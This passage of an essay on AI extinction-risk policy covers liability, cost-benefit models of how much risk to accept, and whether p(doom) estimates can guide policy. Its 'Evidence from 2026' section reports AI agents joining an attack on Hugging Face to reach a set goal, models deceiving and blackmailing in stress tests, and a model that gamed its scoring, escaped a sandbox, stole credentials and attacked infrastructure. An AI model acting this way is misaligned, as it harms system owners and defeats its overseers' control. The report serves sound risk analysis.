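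As the disaster approaches extinction, the damages for even a near miss also become too large for the firm to pay. If the loss is valued at $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of world output, a 0.2 percent chance of it comes to $2 trillion. The firm is worth $1 trillion, so it is judgment-proof even in the near-miss case. Weil's scheme seems better suited to catastrophes that people would survive.

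On September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for a simpler change: civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models over their misuse, according to Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The threat of prison can deter an executive even when the damages would exceed what the company could pay. But prosecutions, like lawsuits, require a court, and none would exist after human extinction.

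### Free markets, except here

Some people who favour free markets nearly everywhere make an exception for the most advanced AI. Markets let people take risks with their own property and trade with others who agree, but extinction risk falls on billions of people who never agreed to it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants frontier development halted, argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that advocating an AI shutdown isn't necessarily contrary to libertarianism. He cites the old saying that a person's right to swing his fists ends where someone else's nose begins. Soares would make AI companies buy "apocalypse insurance" priced so high that they couldn't afford to be reckless, though he doesn't expect any government to do it. Nobody could collect on such a policy, so it would work as a tax, or as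 a ban if the premium were high enough.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more selective about what to restrict. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, he writes that one can be an "accelerationist" about housing, healthcare and nearly everything else "and still be concerned about future AI risks". He calls it pointless for a free society to restrict abilities that are already widespread or cheap to reproduce, and adds that "releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony".

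Dean Ball, who considers himself both a classical liberal and a conservative, goes less far. "I oppose literally almost all AI regulation", he writes in *Before Leviathan Wakes*. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes a private scheme to oversee frontier developers. Companies that joined would be protected from tort suits over their users' misuse, so Ball would reduce the liability that Weil wants to increase.

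An exception for extinction risk isn't arbitrary, since the same reasoning would justify strict rules for engineered pathogens and none for furniture. But greater danger doesn't make officials wiser or harder to lobby, so someone who distrusts them everywhere else still has to explain why they would regulate well here.

### A rule in advance

If lawsuits can't deter extinction, some rule has to apply before the harm, but it needn't be a security control. Trout, for example, would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on regular surveys of experts about the risk. A one-in-10,000 chance of $100 trillion in harm would mean a fee of $10 billion, which a trillion-dollar firm could pay even though it could never pay for the disaster itself. Required safety tests and public money for research would also address some of the failures described above. None of these measures requires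 secrecy, vetted staff or export limits, and secrecy could worsen the shortage of safety research, because other developers can't use findings the government has classified.

Supporters of stricter control can rightly say that a fine imposed after an extinction is as useless as damages, but officials can also punish a company for skipping a required test before anything has gone wrong, while it is still solvent enough for the penalty to matter. This works if inspectors discover the breach in time. If a single undetected breach could kill everyone, occasional inspections look inadequate and the case for prior approval is stronger. The Common Dreams piece supports prior approval. It argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and it asks Congress for licences, independent testing and the power to halt development. It does not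 ask for secrecy or vetted staff, and its examples of successful licensing include medicines and aviation.

Weil doubts that any such agency would know what to require. He argues that no rules an agency could draft would make AI systems of unlimited ability safe, except a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. If he is right, officials reviewing the most capable models would have to either refuse every application or approve some models without knowing they were safe.

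## How much is a cut in extinction risk worth?

A rule that reduces extinction risk may cost money or delay the benefits of AI, so a government needs some way to weigh the reduction in risk against those losses. Agencies already do this for ordinary dangers. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million when they decide whether a road-safety rule or a pollution limit is worth its cost. Several economists have applied the same reasoning to AI. They mostly conclude that society should pay a lot to reduce even a small chance of extinction, but their figures differ enormously because of assumptions that look like technical details.

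### Trading risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, a society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". He chose 10 percent growth, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, as a deliberately generous estimate of AI's benefits.

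Another year of AI is worth having as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. By the agencies' figures, a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so the value is roughly 6. The society should keep using AI until that value reaches growth divided by risk, or 10% / 1% = 10. The value rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose. When the society should stop therefore depends on how rich people must become for the value to reach 10.

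The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, or risk aversion, and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1 ("log utility"), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The value of a year of life is a constant plus the logarithm of consumption, so raising it by 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. With a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

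When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and wellbeing has an upper limit. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57, which takes four and a half years. The accepted risk falls to 4 percent, or to 2 percent when γ is 3. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2 percent a year, growth divided by risk is 5. That is below 6, the value of a year of life today, so the society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

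Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts AI and faces one immediate chance of extinction, or carries on growing at 2 percent a year. The highest risk worth taking is

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

| What AI brings if it doesn't kill everyone | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
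| 10% growth, and the death rate halves | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth is worth little in the second row because, when γ is 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest wellbeing the formula allows. With log utility (γ = 1), wellbeing has no ceiling, and a society would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and most estimates of γ are above 1, so the one-in-three figure is probably the least useful number in the paper. But those estimates describe how individuals treat risks to their own incomes, and they may not apply to extinction.

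The answer also depends on whose preferences count. Poor people gain more from growth, so they should be willing to take a bigger gamble than rich people. But the people deciding may be a few company bosses and political leaders who are unusually willing to take risks.

### What cures for disease change

In the third row of the table, AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter, even when γ is 3, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In Jones's baseline, people discount the future at 1 percent a year on top of the 1 percent chance of dying, so a life of constant wellbeing is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50 good years. With the lower death rate, it is worth 1 / 0.015, or about 67. Fifty is three-quarters of 67, so people should accept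 up to a 25 percent chance of immediate death for the longer lives alone.

This result makes it harder to justify slowing AI down. If AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would mean about 40 million more deaths worldwide, or 0.5 percent of the population. The delay would have to cut extinction risk by about half a percentage point to offset those deaths. That is half of the total risk if the total is 1 percent, but only a fortieth if it is 20 percent. Nobody knows whether AI would improve medicine anywhere near this much, and a smaller improvement would justify less risk.

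Without medical progress, caring more about future generations pushes the acceptable extinction risk towards zero, because more is at stake. But if medicine does progress, the same concern can push the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too.

Jones names two omissions from the model, and accounting for either would strengthen the case for caution. The model leaves out the possibility that society could wait until AI is safer before adopting it. It also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, whereas many people think extinction is much worse.

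### A limit of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and got a far stricter answer. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster.) In their model, AI takes over the world's main decisions and growth rises from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent, unless the AI's goals conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies at once. With their baseline values, a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, society should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. When γ is 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000, more than 4,000 times stricter than the 4.9 percent Jones gets with the same γ.

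Most of the gap comes from the value each model puts on a year of life. Jones sets it at six years' consumption to match what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero for someone living at bare subsistence and derive the value of life from their formula. Their limit of 0.28 percent implies that average consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million per year of life, compared with the agencies' $250,000. Putting Jones's 6 into their formula and changing nothing else raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

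Jones's figure is the better guide because it is based on what people actually give up to avoid danger. But his evidence comes from small risks to individuals, and nobody has measured what people would pay to prevent human extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also consider delayed extinction, which Jones leaves out. An AI might start with good goals and then fail to correct them as circumstances change. If the AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, their baseline society would build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. This result depends on the same inflated value of life, but the possibility of delayed extinction still matters for policy because a test before release could miss a danger that develops decades later.

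### Waiting when harm can't be undone

These models make AI an all-or-nothing choice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let society adopt a new technology one industry at a time and learn about its dangers along the way. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology will lead to a disaster. If it will, the disaster comes at a random date, after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology by then can't go back to the old one. The damage in each industry grows with the power of the technology. An industry should switch when

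extra output now > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × loss if stuck

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a chance of 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls by Bayes' rule to 0.2e^(−1) / (0.2e^(−1) + 0.8), or about 8 percent. The industries where a disaster would do the least damage should switch to the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

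If the new technology improves faster, at 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly here because the possible damage grows faster too, and so much of the benefit lies in the distant future that a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. This holds only when a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. In industries where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

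Left alone, companies switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this. A rule that kept the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it had a longer safe record would partly correct it.

The case for patience depends on society learning about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economic case against early rules rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that people learn mostly from use. If people do learn mostly from use, holding back teaches society less, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this might favour experiments in a few industries. The disasters they consider are things like cyberattacks and disinformation, which cause damage worth one to five times the industry's output. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals would give little protection against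 a system that could kill everyone from the laboratory where a company trained it.

### How much to spend

Suppose instead that someone will build advanced AI whatever happens. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a country should then spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19. Americans cut economic activity by roughly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

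If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. Annual GDP per person is about $85,000, so people should be willing to make a one-time payment of more than a year's income to protect all their remaining years. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that payment comes to about 6 to 12 percent of income a year.

That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that. In Jones's model, spending x reduces the risk according to

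risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how fast spending reduces that share. Jones sets α by asking what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent one year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline, δ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and γ is 2. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives after T = 10 years and gives no weight to future generations.

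Spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the expected value of the lives that would be lost to the removable part of the risk, as a share of a year's GDP. A typical American will have about 30 years left to live when the danger arrives, and after discounting, those years are worth around 120 years' consumption. Multiplying 120 by the 1 percent risk and by the half of it that can be removed gives a WTP of 0.6. The rule then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the country should spend. The country should spend nothing if the risk were 0.1 percent, which would give 0.3, or if money were only a fifth as effective, which would give 0.6.

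In the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also value one future generation as large as today's population. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from nothing to all of it, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

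These results seem inconsistent with the arithmetic Jones began with. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equation in this March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one. If all ten years' costs counted, T would drop out of the rule, the baseline would give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The simulation uses the same equation, so its averages are probably too high and too few of its runs end at zero.

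The argument for heavy spending still works, but only if the risk is at least a few percent or safety is cheaper to buy than Jones assumes. In his baseline, he rather pessimistically assumes that spending a year of American GDP, some $30 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. The first few billion dollars of safety research might do far more good per dollar.

Growiec and Prettner estimate what people would pay to remove the risk completely, and get even larger numbers. With log utility, which gives the lowest prices in their model, people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in that world grows by 30 percent a year, so living on an eighth of it puts people only about seven years behind. The result is of little use for deciding what to spend in a world that grows more slowly.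 They also cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Even if that has since grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, it is about a sixtieth of 1 percent of American GDP.

### Counting only people alive today

Some arguments for reducing extinction risk depend on the trillions of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to make the case without relying on those people. They use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to roads and power plants, comparing a policy's costs and benefits in money. They consider disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not anyone survived, including those caused by nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

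They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of such a disaster in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

1. A disaster that kills 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people gives each American a 5/9 chance of dying, so the package lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
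2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

The package comfortably passes a cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even if future people are given no weight. The total excludes lives saved abroad. With inputs Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

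Most steps in this calculation are deliberately cautious, but the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk is weakly supported. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to picture a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one of every thousand. That seems plausible, but the thought experiment isn't evidence for it. Most of the money would also go to biosecurity, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the result can't show that spending on AI in particular is worthwhile. However, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by only about 1 in 65,000.

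Jones's baseline and the Shulman and Thornley package use similar values for a life but make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. By Jones's formula, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut 20 times as large, though across three dangers rather than one. If Jones is right about effectiveness, their package fails a cost-benefit test. Nobody has good data on how effective the spending would be, and that affects the answer more than whether a life is worth $7 million or $12 million.

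### When tiny probabilities take over

Multiplying a probability by a loss can go badly wrong when the loss has no upper limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) gives the best-known demonstration, which economists call the dismal theorem. If there is a 10 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, a 5 percent chance of losing $2 trillion, a 2.5 percent chance of losing $4 trillion, and so on forever, each possibility adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail, because the probability of extreme losses shrinks slowly as the losses grow. The theorem also assumes that people value extra consumption more and more as they approach having none. They would then give up almost anything today to soften the worst case, and cost-benefit analysis stops working because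 the benefit has no limit.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who also works on climate change, thought the theorem would justify spending too much on tiny risks. By his calculation, as Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports, it implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but concludes that the theorem holds only under special conditions that many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three widely used climate models and found that two don't support the theorem, while the third does at low discount rates.

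Oddly, extinction is easier to handle than Weitzman's near-starvation. Jones's models count death as zero wellbeing, so losing everyone is a huge but finite loss. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion. Avoiding a 1-in-100-billion chance of losing them is worth $800,000, which seems like a sensible amount to spend on preventing a remote asteroid risk.

The trouble returns if future people count as much as present ones. If the future might hold a million times as many people as are alive today, even a one-in-a-trillion cut in extinction risk would be worth $80 billion. This reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley say that the argument "overshoots" because a government that followed it would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for things like underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. This is largely why they want governments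 to stick to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Tiny probabilities are also easy to invent on either side. Someone who opposes a licence for AI can claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that slower research will leave humanity defenceless against a future plague, and the $80 billion then counts against the licence. Nobody can tell which of two such small probabilities is larger.

The objection is much weaker against a risk of 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. People who refuse to act on one-in-a-trillion chances still want roads to be safe. But even if the total risk is large, a single rule may barely reduce it. A rule that cut extinction risk by one in a million would be worth $3.3 billion to Americans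 alive today, yet would be very hard to distinguish from a rule that did nothing.

### A price without an instrument

People who agree on what a cut in risk is worth can still disagree about how to get it. Jones ends his paper on spending by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and use the money for safety research. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package is also mostly research. Acemoglu and Lensman favour taxes and temporary bans on use in particular industries.

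Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose something closer to a licence in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They find that a tax can't produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each expects. In their scheme, the regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must test it in a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. This is a form of prior approval without the other security controls. None of these economists worked out whether a full set of security controls would reduce the risk enough to justify the cost.

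Suppose the full set of controls cost $100 billion over ten years. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, controls that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $546 billion more than they cost. But if secrecy held back safety research, or strict licences sent developers to a less careful country, the risk might rise by 0.1 percentage points instead, and the same controls would do $746 billion of net harm. Putting a higher value on each life makes both figures larger, but it doesn't show whether the controls would raise or lower the risk.

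## Can policy rest on estimates of extinction risk?

Most of the calculations in the last section relied on an assumed probability. Jones made his up, and Acemoglu and Lensman doubled a figure from a survey. Published estimates vary too widely to be much help. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A government could pick a number from that range to justify either a ban or doing nothing.

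### What the estimates measure

In autumn 2023, the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The question sets no deadline. It also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs, so the 5 percent figure isn't an estimate of extinction alone.

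Answers also depend on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues' respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Another survey in 2023 asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when people gave a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of the form "1 in X", according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025). When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?", it found little concern about an existential threat, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports.

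The choice of respondents matters as well. At a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent when asked nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to come. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert finished with a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events such as wars and elections, gave 0.38 percent (Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers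 varied far less than the humans' did, probably because the models were averaging what people had already written.

Some recent surveys cover disasters smaller than extinction. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a severe cyberattack might cause losses that large without killing anyone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a higher threshold, though still one that humanity could survive. In May and June of that year, it asked a panel for the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030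 was still just a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if AI by then matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work.

Current and former staff at AI companies have given higher numbers, usually in a sentence or two. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was a personal view, and that he later called the risk from today's models low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent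 within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). An average of these figures would not be meaningful, because they differ in the outcome, time period and assumptions they cover.

### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that none of these probabilities is reliable enough to inform policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory supported by data, or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, such as accidents among drivers in the same city. But nothing like extinction from AI has happened before, and the suggested substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, reveal little about whether humans could control a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can roughly estimate how often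 huge asteroid impacts occur by combining physics with data on thousands of small ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Personal judgement is worth something if the forecaster has a good record.

They doubt that a forecaster's record could ever show skill at estimating very small risks. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a forecast below 1 percent, telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. So many would be needed because their forecasts would differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. An expert could therefore put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 percent and still have an excellent record.

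Those numbers are large partly because the two forecasters in this set-up predict different events, most of them ordinary. A test limited to rare dangers would expose a large error much sooner. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, and those estimates are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A forecaster who got that result was therefore probably too gloomy. But few people have made 300 such forecasts, and a good record on asteroids and epidemics might not carry over to AI.

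Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Extinction forecasters can't discover their biases by comparing their forecasts with outcomes, as election forecasters can.

They also object on political grounds that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who loses access to open-weight models is owed a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. Some people who take the danger seriously concede part of this. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, called a 10 percent risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in September 2026, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five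 Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

### What unreliable numbers can still do

The unreliability of extinction risk estimates doesn't justify assuming that the risk is low. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. An official who gives the concerned group a one in ten chance of being right should estimate the risk at 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.6 percent. The official would have to be almost certain that the concerned group is wrong to reach a figure close to the sceptics', and the arguments about missing data and theory can't support that much confidence.

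The same doubts apply to forecasts on the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented under their essay that this is also a claim about an unprecedented event.

Some of the forecasts behind estimates of extinction risk can be tested, too. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities let people track who keeps being right about AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, one group of forecasters did well at predicting AI's 2025 scores on research benchmarks, and three-quarters of that group gave more than a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. By contrast, the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in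 mathematics. By September 2026 it was answering questions that had been open for decades, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes. These results make low estimates of extinction risk less convincing when they rest on slow progress, but they don't test anyone's judgement about whether a very capable AI would kill people.

A harder problem for policy is that many estimates already include a guess about what governments will do. Suppose someone agrees with Williams that the risk is 70 percent without regulation or a slowdown, but thinks there is a 90 percent chance that one of them will happen and remove the danger. That person's overall estimate is 7 percent. If a government takes the 7 percent as a reason not to act, the risk goes back to 70 percent. Forecasts are more useful when they estimate the risk both with and without a particular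 policy. The panel's estimates of 2 percent and 10 percent come close to this, but they compare slow progress with fast progress, and a law cannot simply choose slow progress.

Lohn suggests that officials stop asking for a single number. A gambler who sees three faces of a die, one marked with a star and two blank, might guess a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But the other three faces are hidden, so the evidence guarantees a star on only one face in six and rules it out on only two. Lohn calls the share of faces known to have a star (1/6) Belief, and the share that could have one (4/6) Plausibility. Similarly, an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent may have evidence that points a quarter towards it and three-quarters away. Or the expert may have evidence worth 0.1 percent in favour and 0.3 percent against, and no idea about the rest. The ratio is the same, but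 the second expert knows almost nothing, and new research could change that estimate a lot.

### The atmosphere in 1942

In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly objected that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks acceptable, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. The article's example of good practice is from work on the atomic bomb in 1942, when scientists worried that the heat of an explosion might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such a reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it. They found that it couldn't, and the first test went ahead three years later.

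The Manhattan Project's calculation of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a useful precedent, but it supports the people worried about AI at least as much as their critics. The scientists who wanted to explode the bomb did the calculation themselves before the test, without waiting for proof that the air would burn. They could do it because they understood how heat and nuclear reactions behave. AI developers have no equivalent calculation. If the lesson is to investigate until the evidence can support the decision, developers without such evidence would have to wait, which is close to what supporters of prior approval want.

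The article is more convincing about particular warnings. Amodei's claim that a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months is specific enough to investigate now. Engineers can measure how well models break into computers and how quickly defenders notice. Claims about a machine smarter than any human are much harder to test, because nobody has one to examine.

### Evidence from 2026

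The July attack on Hugging Face gave researchers evidence to study besides opinions. About 700 AI agents took part in order to solve a problem they had been set, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is some evidence that capable systems will use harmful means to reach ordinary goals, though people also detected the behaviour and responded. In August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls, Gulf News reports. GZERO Media calls dangers like this "crisis risks", which could cause panic and deaths without ending civilization.

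Controlled tests have produced similar behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic have seen models behave deceptively in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulations, according to Financial Express. In another experiment, a model trained on tasks whose scoring it could cheat broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish its assignment. The researchers designed these tests to see what models do when given the opportunity, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in normal use. But they make it less likely that the Hugging Face attack was a freak event.

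The pace of progress matters too. Financial Express also reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that results inside the company had made "recursive self-improvement" seem more likely, meaning that AI systems would help build more capable ones. If that happens by 2030, the panel's "rapid" scenario, with its 10 percent estimate, will be more relevant than the slow one. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's internal results.

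Findings like these haven't settled the argument, partly because each one may justify only a small change in someone's estimate. Suppose each was twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one. A sceptic who started at 0.1 percent should then move to 0.2 percent after one finding and 0.8 percent after three, and would need about nine independent findings of that strength to reach the concerned group's 25 percent. People also disagree about how strong each finding is as evidence. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules, so in their view an early accident might lower the long-run risk.

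Counting deaths caused by AI so far would not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from those deaths would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But the trend would describe current technology, and the people worried about extinction are mostly worried about future systems.

### How large would the risk have to be?

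A researcher quoted by Marcus, the cognitive scientist and AI critic, suggests that people don't need an exact probability of doom, only to know whether it is high enough to change what they would do. American agencies have a method for this called break-even analysis. They have used it for counterterrorism rules because they can estimate what airport screening costs but not how likely an attack is. If a rule costs $100 million a year and an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the rule breaks even if it prevents one attack a century. Officials then ask whether it could plausibly do that.

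The same method works for extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A rule that costs $300 billion a year, about 1 percent of American output, breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by

$300 billion / $3.4 quadrillion = 0.0088%, or about 1 in 11,000

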